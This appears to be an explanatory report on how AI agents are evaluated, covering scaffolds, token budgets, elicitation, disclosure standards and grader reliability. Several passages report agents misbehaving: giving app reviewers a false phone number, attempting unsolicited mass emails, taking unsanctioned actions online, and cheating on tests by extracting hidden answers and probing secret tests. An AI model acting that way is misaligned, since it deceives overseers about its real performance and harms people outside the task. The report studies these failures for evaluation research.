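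A further run on the tables question with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, provides better evidence. That agent also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no original contribution. It managed its money badly in a different way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. The result therefore does not depend on OpenClaw alone, though it applies only to models of mid-2026. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

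### What a single run can establish

Kapoor and colleagues defend running such experiments only once or twice. They argue that measuring average performance requires large samples, but one success is enough to show that something is possible. They are right, but one run gives little information about the success rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single success is compatible with any success rate above 5%, and a single failure with any rate below 95%.

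A true success rate of only 5% on the app task would give Apple good reason to worry, but an agent with that rate would be no use to a firm that wanted to publish its own app on schedule. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 45 attempts would have a 90% chance of publishing at least one app, and building and submitting them all would cost about $1,100. The team also accepts that single runs cannot rank models, because results may differ more between two runs of the same agent than between two agents.

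The reply does not cover failures. Two rejected papers cannot show that research of this kind is beyond the models, and Kirgis and colleagues describe their evidence as early. Their case depends less on the number of papers than on the logs, in which the same mistakes recur across five runs, including two pilots. The team spent more than a hundred hours on those logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the experiment. Reading logs can make a small sample more informative, but it also leaves more room for interpretation. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their first ideas.

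### Repetition, human help and selective publication

A run cannot be repeated exactly because websites and reviewers change, and later agents may find an account of the earlier run online. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of realism. They distinguish repeating a run from checking its analysis, and say that published logs make such checks possible.

That works only if the logs are public. The team released the app experiment's logs. In the research experiment, they withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the tables question, because the original study had not yet been published. Outsiders can therefore fully check only one of the two main runs. Shadow evaluations are repeatable in a looser sense, since another group can follow the same procedure with new unpublished papers.

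Human help can also lead readers to credit the agent with something a person did. A log of interventions reduces this problem. Help makes a success less impressive, but it also makes a failure stronger evidence that the agent can't do the task. In the research experiment, the team gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly, but the reviewers still rejected both.

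Selective publication is harder to rule out. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can send many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only those accepted. An evaluator could do the same with open-world evaluations by trying several tasks and reporting the most striking one. Many accounts come only from the people who ran the experiment. For instance, when Derrick Choi of OpenAI had the company's model spend 25 hours building a design tool, no one outside the company checked the result.

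The CRUX team takes some precautions. According to Princeton, it planned to publish a new experiment every one or two months, which leaves less room for cherry-picking than occasional demonstrations do. It also asked 12 co-authors for predictions before the research experiment. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nine of the 11 who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

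The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. This matters because the rejections fit their view and they chose both the task and the standard. The team recommends that groups with different expectations run such tests. A public register that listed every experiment before it started would also help, because outsiders could then count the experiments that were never published.

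### Harm to people outside the test

Cost reports for open-world evaluations list tokens, computing and staff time, but leave out the agent's effects on people who never agreed to take part. In the app experiment, the agent took up the time of Apple's reviewers and gave them a false phone number, which happened to be one reserved for fiction. In AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals on the internet, they tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

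The potential harm is greater when the ability under test is hacking. In July 2026, AISI made 122 runs with live internet access and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about one run in 12. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July. An agent that strays beyond its task in The Last Ones can reach only another virtual machine if the simulation is properly sealed, but on the live internet it may reach a stranger's machine.

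In the app experiment, Kapoor and colleagues kept the agent in a virtual machine, checked its progress once a day and required a person to approve the app's release. The false phone number got past all three safeguards. The team now recommends a real-time monitor, which could catch such an action sooner. But the monitor would have to stop the agent before the action took effect, because some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

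They also ask developers to grant outside evaluators a safe harbour, a promise not to penalise them for safety tests that break the developer's terms of service. This would protect the evaluator from the developer, but it would not protect a third party whose systems the agent entered, and the developer has no authority to consent on the third party's behalf.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by blocking most of the internet, using copies of real websites or asking permission from everyone the agent might contact, but each measure makes the test less realistic. When the task is to publish a breathing app, the remaining risk is small and the realism is probably worth it. In a test of cyber-attacks, a mistake could damage a stranger's systems, so the case for a sealed network is much stronger, even though the results are less certain to hold outside it.

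## The case for letting evaluators choose their set-up and report it in full

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on ARC-AGI-3, its test of whether agents can work out the rules of game-like environments as they play. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness (scaffold), which is neutral between companies, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

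An evaluator committed to one fixed scaffold would have published only the first score. Supporters of the third view would want both scores published. They think evaluators should be free to give each model the set-up that suits it, as long as they grade every model the same way and describe in full what they did.

The 62.7% figure, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like one, is for comparing Astra with other companies' models in the same neutral software. The 99.9% figure measures how well Astra can do with software made for it. A government that wants to know the limits of Astra's abilities needs the 99.9% figure. So does a firm that would use Astra through OpenAI's own products, if those products manage context in the same way.

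Either figure can mislead on its own. Readers who saw only the first would conclude that much of the test was beyond Astra. With only the second, they might compare it with a rival's score from the Standard harness and credit Astra with a lead partly due to the software. The 37-point gap does not show that Astra improved, because both scores date from the same day.

### Why failures need more checking than successes

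If an agent completes a task without cheating, it can do the task, but a failure may be due to a poor set-up, as when o3 failed every software repair in one of HAL's scaffolds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) makes the same point about prompts in guidance it completed in July 2026, because evaluators who use a prompt that works badly with a model learn little about what the model could do with a better one.

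Evaluators use elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and budget until a model performs as well as it can. The case for it is strongest in tests of dangerous abilities. Someone who wants a model to break into a network will try other prompts and tools if the first ones fail, so an evaluator who stops after one set-up has tried less hard than most attackers would.

The best possible performance may be the wrong thing to measure for everyday uses, because a firm's staff may never find the set-up that produces it. The Network therefore defines elicitation more broadly, as bringing out the level of performance relevant to the evaluator's question. For a customer-service product, that is how the model would perform in practice. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agree that the choice between measuring best-case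 and expected-use performance depends on the purpose of the test.

### Which parts to standardise

The Network distinguishes how an evaluation generates outputs, through prompts and settings, from how it judges them. It recommends always using the same criteria, graders and rubrics (written marking schemes) for every model, so that the judging is comparable. How strictly to standardise generation depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

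There is good reason to treat prompts and grading differently, because a better prompt can change what the agent does, whereas a more lenient grader raises the score without changing the agent's work. If one evaluator counts a software repair as a success when it passes automated tests, and another asks the project's maintainers if they would accept it, their success rates measure different things. Evaluators don't need to choose their own grading method to bring out a model's best performance.

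In a quiz, the model answers and then the grader compares the answer with the key. Generation and judging are harder to separate when evaluating agents. A strict parser, for example, is part of the scaffold, but it also acts as a grader when it rejects a sensible tool call. Similarly, allowing an agent ten attempts and crediting the best one gives it more chances to succeed and also makes the scoring rule more generous.

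The environment can affect results independently of the agents' prompts and the grading. A misconfigured router in AISI's hardened network, for example, made the attack easier without changing either. To compare models on a long task, evaluators therefore need to use the same environment as well as the same grader.

The Network did not design its distinction for these cases. Its guidance covers automated tests of models and explicitly excludes agentic and open-world evaluations. The Network notes that many of the practices also apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration. It refers evaluators to other works on these questions, including METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's next guidance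 will give particular attention to agents.

### Choosing a set-up without inflating the score

Evaluators who try many set-ups can easily mistake luck for ability. Suppose an agent would succeed half the time in any of eight set-ups, and an evaluator runs it ten times in each and publishes the best result. Some set-ups will do better than others by chance, so the published score will average about 72% rather than 50%.

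To avoid this, the Network recommends tuning the set-up on one group of test items and reporting results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, with no overlap. It considers failing to separate these groups one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. In the example above, the average would return to 50% in fresh runs on unseen tasks.

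For GPQA Diamond, this split would leave about 40 to 60 questions for the final score. For a suite of 20 long tasks, it would leave only four to six, and one success more or less would move the score by about 20 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of each set usually matters more, but an evaluator can't split The Last Ones at all, because it is a single task.

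Evaluators can tune the set-up on similar but shorter tasks and save the long task for the final runs. This prevents them from choosing a set-up because of a lucky run on the long task, but it may miss settings that matter only in long runs, such as how the scaffold summarises older messages.

### What the reporting proposals require

If evaluators are free to choose their set-ups, others need a good report of what they did to interpret the results. Several organisations have proposed rules for such reports. NIST, the US standards agency, released guidance called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 as an initial public draft for voluntary use and invited comments until 31 March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The Network's July guidance still cites the initial draft, so the document was not yet final then. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial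 Public Draft* (2026) and Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) describe the NIST draft's main practices.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), sets out principles meant for all kinds of evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for reports on audits of AI systems. In May 2026, OpenAI published its own recommendations in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises what evaluators need to disclose.

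Two further proposals deal less with the contents of a report. Appendix 3 to the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets standards for the evaluation itself. According to the Network, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is not due to a fault in the test, such as the misconfigured router. The other proposal, on relations between evaluators and companies, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of independent evaluation organisations. The Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets out its terms and also recommends a standard called AEF-1.

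The table compares what evaluators would document or publish under these proposals. It leaves out METR's protocol, which is an example of how to evaluate agents rather than a list of things to disclose.

| Item | NIST draft | Network | ISED | Added by other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the test measures and how people will use the results | What the evaluator is testing for | The aim, and the contexts of use it applies to | *Audit Cards*: scope, goal and type of evaluation |
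| Tasks | Whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or is a proxy | The same, with the version of the evaluation | Contents, languages, date and whether the tasks are public | *Audit Cards*: criteria for when the evaluation becomes obsolete |
| Model and settings | Settings of the evaluation protocol | Model version, provider, code version, prompts, reasoning effort and safeguards | Model version, temperature and prompts | OpenAI: access to tools, and the scaffold |
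| Search for a good set-up | A principle of protocol design | Each change, the reason for it and its effect, including discarded settings | No separate item | OpenAI: elicitation methods |
| Resources | Cost control, as a principle of protocol design | Number of trials and reasoning effort | No separate item | *Audit Cards*: computing, time and money |
| Grading | Scoring settings, such as trials per item | Metric, method of combining trials, and checks of AI judges against people | Formula or code, the AI judge's version and prompt, or the human graders' rubric | OpenAI: checks on the results |
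| Uncertainty and limits | Confidence intervals or standard errors, and suitably qualified claims | Similar measures of uncertainty, and known limitations | Confidence intervals in almost every case, and where results may not generalise | EU Code: evidence of validity and reproducibility |
| Detailed results | Results for each item, and transcripts as an emerging practice | Full logs of the model and any AI judge, kept on file | As much as is safe for the audience | AI Evaluator Forum: findings and evidence, after limited redaction |

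The Network covers the search for a set-up most thoroughly, because it asks for the settings that the evaluator tried and rejected. A report that describes only the chosen set-up would satisfy ISED, but it would not show how many set-ups the evaluator had tried. ISED is stronger on conflicts of interest. It calls for evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, as does *Audit Cards*, which also covers how the evaluators were selected and paid.

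Detailed results matter because an average can hide how an agent fails. In the research behind its comment to NIST, the Princeton University group tested 14 models, with five runs per task. The group explains that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. The first is easier to use safely, since people can take over the tasks it can't do. The group also wants evaluators to state whether a claim applies to an agent that a person supervises or to one that works alone. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to work under supervision but not alone.

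### A minimal report on one long task

A useful report can fit on a page. In this invented example, an evaluator tests an agent called Model A on moving a company's accounts into a new database.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can Model A, at its best, move a mid-sized company's accounts without human help? |
| Model | Version of 1 September, through the developer's API, with high reasoning effort and safeguards on |
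| Scaffold and tools | Developer's own coding agent, version 3.2, with a command line and no internet access; prompts attached |
| Environment | Simulated company network, version 1.1, reset before every run |
| Human baseline | Two engineers took 13 and 18 hours |
| Budget | 50 million tokens and 24 hours per run |
| Elicitation | Two engineers spent 30 hours trying six set-ups on three similar tasks, and had not run the final task before |
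| Grading | A program compares all 40,000 records with the correct ones; any difference is a failure |
| Main result | 4 successes in 10 runs (95% confidence interval: 12% to 74%) |
| Result in a common scaffold | 1 success in 10 runs with the same budget (under 1% to 45%) |
| Failures in the main runs | Four with wrong records, two that ran out of tokens |
| Human help | None |
| Cost | $90 per run, $1,800 for all 20 final runs, plus staff time |
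| Interests | Free access from the developer, no payment, and no right for the developer to change the findings |
| Withheld | The company's records, so that they don't enter training data; approved researchers may read the full logs |
| Limits | One simulated company; the result does not establish that the agent is reliable enough to work alone |

Most of the entries help prevent a specific misreading. The exact version matters because two checkpoints can share a name, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. The causes of failure matter because a larger budget might help the two runs that ran out of tokens, but would probably do little for the four with wrong records. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the evaluator can't claim the developer's scaffold is better, even though it produced four times as many successes.

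### Why disclosure does not make results comparable

Suppose one company reports that its agent completes 70% of a task suite in the company's own scaffold with 50 million tokens a run. Another reports 60% in a different scaffold with 10 million tokens. Readers of full reports could see that they shouldn't rank the two agents on these scores, but they couldn't work out what the second agent would have scored with the first one's budget. This is the most serious weakness of the third view, since many people consult evaluations to choose between models.

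A partial remedy is to follow ARC Prize and run each model both in a common set-up and in the best one the evaluator can find. Readers can then compare models on their scores in the common set-up, and use the other scores to see how much it understates each model's ability. The extra cost depends on the task. Ten more full-length runs of The Last Ones would cost about $850 for Claude Opus 4.6, which a government institute can easily afford. Repeating the CRUX team's research experiment in a second scaffold would take another six days and cost up to $3,000 per run for the model alone.

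Even two well-documented scores can lose their context when other people quote them. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true only of the higher score. The Next Web (2026) headlined an article "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model", which wrongly gives the model no credit, since the harness can't score anything without one. According to UK AISI, the members of the Network agree that non-specialists should be able to understand an evaluation's main findings. For results like these, that means naming the set-up next to the score every time, rather than in an appendix.

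### Unequal effort

The best set-up in a report is only the best one the evaluator found. A developer knows its own model well, may have trained it for a particular scaffold and can assign a team to elicitation for weeks, whereas SecureBio had four business days with Astra. If a developer spends weeks on the set-up for its own model and an afternoon on the set-up for a rival's, the difference in scores will partly reflect the difference in effort.

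Keeping the final tasks unseen corrects for luck in the choice of a set-up, but it doesn't remove this bias. The developer's set-up may really be better, and the rival's model might have improved just as much with the same attention.

The direction of a company's bias depends on whether a high score would help or hurt it. *Audit Cards* cites research from several fields showing that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to game the process. A high score in a launch announcement helps the company, so it has reason to work harder to get good results from its own model than from its rivals'. In a test of dangerous abilities, a high score might delay the launch, so the same company has reason not to look too hard for those abilities.

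Evaluators can report how many hours and tokens they spent on each model and how many set-ups they tried. Spending equal hours on each model would be fairer, though a team that has worked with one model for a year will get more out of each hour with it. Publishing how each model's score changed during tuning would also help. If one model's score had levelled off while another's was still rising when the evaluator stopped, the second score is more likely to be an underestimate.

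Another option is to have the same third parties test every company's models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give their internal evaluations to third parties, who would run them on a wider range of models and share the results while keeping the tests private. The same team could then make a similar effort for each model. In the meantime, the essay suggests, AI companies could agree on shared methods for running public benchmarks. That would make the scores easier to compare but bring back the problem of choosing one set-up for models that work best in different ones.

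### Secret and dangerous details

ISED makes openness the default but lists three kinds of information that evaluators should consider withholding: datasets with safety-critical contents, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that could end up in training data. It distinguishes what evaluators can tell the public from what they can tell the developer and trusted bodies such as governments. Evaluators who can't publish a dataset can still explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps include synthetic examples.

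Developers can use published tasks to generate similar ones for training, so ISED concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce the risk of contamination only by withholding a large proportion of the test. An evaluator with hundreds of questions can still publish some as examples, but one whose whole test is a single long task has to choose between showing readers what the agent did and being able to reuse the task.

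Hacking tests pose a harder problem for the third view. The prompts and tools that brought out a model's best performance could serve as instructions for an attacker, so the evaluator can't safely publish them. Elicitation matters most in these tests, but public disclosure is also most restricted. ISED's distinction between audiences helps, because a government institute could check the details in private, but the public would then have to trust the institute's judgement rather than check the evidence.

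Commercial secrecy also limits what evaluators can report. For example, an outside evaluator can report that an OpenAI model ran at "high" reasoning effort, but not what that setting means. The AI Evaluator Forum would let companies redact findings to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but only through a time-limited process. It also wants narrower non-disclosure agreements. These limits are sensible, although "intellectual property" could cover most of a company's scaffold.

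### Who could compel disclosure

NIST's draft is voluntary, and neither the Network nor ISED claims any power to enforce its guidance. UK AISI reports that participants in the Network's discussions did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. ISED warns that rigid requirements could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle check a company's published scores against its internal records. But a company that refused to publish its elicitation methods would at most be breaking a promise, so outsiders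 could not use the accord to force it to publish them.

Embedded evaluators could learn more, because they would work inside the company. On 12 September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter six days later. The signatories ask for evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, full editorial control, and protection from retaliation. They also want evaluators to be free to speak to the company's board and to publish disagreements among themselves and with the company's staff.

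Evaluators embedded in a company could address several problems that a published report can't. They could look up how many set-ups the company had tried, how much it had spent on each model and what it had left out. They could also confirm publicly that a secret elicitation method existed and worked, without describing it.

The weakness of embedding evaluators is that the company grants their access and can withdraw it, so they have the same conflict of interest that METR has disclosed. The letter proposes to standardise, codify and enforce the conditions, and gives AEF-1 as an example. It links to work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as evidence of early adoption, but these are evaluators, and acceptance by the companies matters more. Staff from all three organisations signed the letter in a personal capacity. They have expertise in the subject, and their employers would benefit from better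 access and secure funding.

The EU has stronger legal powers. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act, which the Code supports, lets the European Commission demand information from companies that provide general-purpose models and fine those that fail to supply it. The Commission would then have the details, but other evaluators could use them only if the Commission or the company released them.

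Benchmark owners and buyers can press for full reports without a new law. A leaderboard's owner can refuse to list a result without a full report, though a company can still publish the score in its own announcement. Buyers have more leverage. Smith notes that organisations increasingly use automated benchmarks to decide which AI systems to buy. A government department could refuse to consider any score reported without the model version, scaffold, budget and elicitation history, and could ask for the confidential parts of the report under the contract.

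## Why different evaluators get different results

When two evaluators get different results, they often can't find the cause. Epoch AI could not establish exactly why its GPQA Diamond score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was lower than Anthropic's. Organisations often don't report the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. On a quiz, few other things could cause a difference, and changing these two barely affects newer models' scores. When Epoch AI varied both with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on such a short test.

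Evaluators testing an agent can differ in many more ways, from the model version they use to the statistic they report as the headline result. Some of these differences change the score by a point or two, while others can multiply it.

### The model and the route to it

Two evaluators can test different models under the same name. AISI, for example, tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one finished The Last Ones twice as often. AISI reported in May 2026 that the later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 runs.

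Safeguards can also cause evaluators' scores to differ. If a model refuses to attack a server, the grader records a failure, although the refusal reflects the developer's policy rather than the model's skill. METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer guardrails. An evaluator who has only the public version may get a lower score on the same hacking task. METR did not publish separate scores for the two versions, so its results don't show how large this effect is.

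Many companies sell access to the same open models, each on its own servers. When Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on several open models through different providers, every model's score depended on the provider. Epoch AI averaged four runs for each and counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers. Some providers rejected requests because there were too many, some returned empty replies, and some cut replies off well before the advertised length. Requests to Amazon's Bedrock went through an intermediary, and the instruction on reasoning effort was lost on the way, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of effort.

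Providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This is a problem for evaluators, who want to publish results soon after a release. Epoch AI normally fixes serving errors before it publishes a score, so its leaderboard should be less affected than this experiment suggests.

The API format an evaluator uses also affects results, even on the developer's own servers. Many evaluators send every request in OpenAI's older Chat Completions format because nearly all providers accept it, but Anthropic supports only some of its features through that format. OpenAI reports up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified with its newer format. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a gain of 23 percentage points on TAU-bench with its own. Both companies have an interest in high scores, but evaluators could check these figures cheaply.

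### The scaffold

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and the open Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. It considers the scaffold the largest single influence on agent test results, especially for weaker models. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows that the effect can also be large for a leading model.

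Published comparisons often combine a change of scaffold with other changes. For example, *Cybench* (2024) tests agents on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles. In its experiments, the agent could remember only its last three steps, and most runs had a 15-step limit. The American and British institutes ran the same puzzles under different conditions, and their best model averaged 26.5%. *Cybench* warns that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. A reader cannot tell how much of any difference in scores comes from memory, step limits or the models.

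### The token budget

A low token cap makes the longest tasks impossible but leaves short ones almost unaffected. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task with the time the task takes a person, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model that AISI tested finished a task called The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have reported a success rate of zero for all of them.

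UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, tested how token budgets affect agents' results on their private cyber tasks, letting agents work for up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates increased by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain required twice as many additional tokens as the last. The average run at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10.

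Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so changing the token budget can change the gap between two models as well as their scores. For the best models, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it is probably longer than any task the agents attempted. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours.

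The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

Outside hacking, the effect of a larger budget depends on the subject. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The larger budgets added an average of 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, and about as much on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so each is worth about 8 points. The gain was 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, and HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

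The size of these gains depends on the starting budget. UK AISI's summary reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues start from the top of the range that evaluators normally use, which is already 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro and 7.3 million for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. From there, Terminal-Bench gains only 1.3 points. Someone who read only the summary would think that software tests badly need larger budgets, while someone who read only the paper's averages would miss that this is true when the current budget is 1 million tokens.

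Evaluators must also decide how many answers an agent may submit in a run, and whether to tell it when an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9 points when the agent got no feedback and 25 when it did. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct. This is reasonable for a hacking task, because a real attacker also finds out whether a password works. It is less reasonable for a medical or scientific question, because a user who could confirm the right answer would have little need to ask the agent.

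### What the joint exercise found about budgets

In 2025, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested agents together to improve their methods. In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, called Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 mostly easier puzzles. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the standard set-up as 10 attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes, which seems to show that larger budgets don't help.

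In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analyse the logs in detail to explain why larger token budgets stopped helping much. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but it was mostly repeating itself. In 55% of its runs, it wrote nearly the same reasoning twice in a row. Model F often stopped well before the limit. For both models, the gains from extra tokens had levelled off before 1 million tokens.

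UK AISI acknowledges that stronger models may behave differently. Extra tokens help only an agent that can notice a mistake, abandon a bad approach and keep track of what it has tried. In AISI's work with Irregular, the models that gained most from large budgets date from November 2025, and they kept solving tasks long after 5 million tokens. The joint exercise also had no higher-budget data for Model F on Cybench, so its result on the harder benchmark comes from a single model.

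Seah and colleagues recommend setting the token limit beyond the point of diminishing returns, which evaluators can find by first testing a comparable model. This is sensible, but if each generation of models makes better use of tokens than the last, a limit chosen with last year's model will be too low for this year's. Evaluators also need to check that the new model's success rate has levelled off at the chosen limit.

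The participants also tried changing the prompt and removing one of the agent's tools, but neither change had a significant effect. When an agent lost its Python tool, it ran Python from the command line, and when it lost the command line, it issued the same commands from inside Python. However, removing the Python tool raised token use on Intercode at least 13-fold, which would have caused many more failures under a tight token limit.

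On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed, possibly because Model F's other settings limited the randomness. But the same report's key findings attribute the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error, so an evaluator who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

### Memory, processors and broken environments

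An agent that writes and runs software needs memory and processing time, but evaluators rarely report how much they allow. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began with a discrepancy between the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and those on the official leaderboard. The benchmark lists recommended resources for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a run as soon as it exceeded them, while the leaderboard's system let runs exceed them briefly.

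Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. Between the strictest setting and the loosest, the share of runs that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points, more than the gap between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

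Fewer crashes account for only part of the gain. Up to three times the recommended resources, crashes became rarer but the success rate did not clearly change, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, successes increased faster than crashes declined, because agents could now use methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software packages. In one task that required fitting a statistical model, some agents began by installing a standard set of data-science tools and ran out of memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from economical agents to those that make good use of heavy tools.

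The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until they know that the set-ups match. It has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but has not measured this. A developer can avoid this problem by reserving hardware for its tests, but outside evaluators can't easily do so.

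Broken environments can lower a model's score more than restrictive ones. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode logs for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found signs of environment bugs in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task required a file from the internet that a person could open in a browser but the virtual machine could not reach. Both models failed all ten attempts.

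These percentages are not the share of failures that the bugs caused, because a keyword search also catches runs that would have failed anyway and misses faults described in other words. Seah and colleagues think the tasks were still solvable and that more capable models would probably have worked around the bugs. If so, the same bugs would lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's and exaggerate the difference between them.

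### Which tasks count

Evaluators sometimes run only part of a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 67% and 71% on the full set, a narrow range because only 23 problems were left out. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark and dropped the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so they warn against comparing their absolute scores with published ones.

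Changing the task suite can also change an estimated trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes version 1.1 of its measure as the same method with a larger suite. When METR (2026) introduced this version, its estimate of how long time horizons had taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates did not include exactly the same models.

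Estimates of long time horizons depend on very few tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and AISI has six cyber tasks of eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, one faulty or unusually easy task can noticeably change the result for a leading model.

### Disagreement between graders

Automatic graders can be too strict. Epoch AI's grading program gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, worse than random guessing.

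Language models are more flexible graders, but they make errors of judgement. The other strand of the joint exercise tested, in nine languages, whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Human annotators and two language models judged each agent's actions and final answer. On average, one model disagreed with the annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In one task, someone asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and both models judged the request harmless. The models also tended to pass agents that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while the annotators failed them.

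Zhu and colleagues found much better agreement in UniACE, but their graders had the easier task of checking agents' work against the benchmarks' success criteria. The graders in the joint exercise had to decide whether a whole course of action was safe, which people may not agree on either. For example, the participants discussed whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

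A disagreement rate of 23% can move a pass rate by at most 23 points, and by less when errors in opposite directions cancel. But in most languages the models were more lenient than the people, so the errors would not cancel completely. An evaluator who relied on either model would probably rate agents as safer than one who relied on people.

### How to score an agent that cheats

METR counts an agent as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were.

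METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

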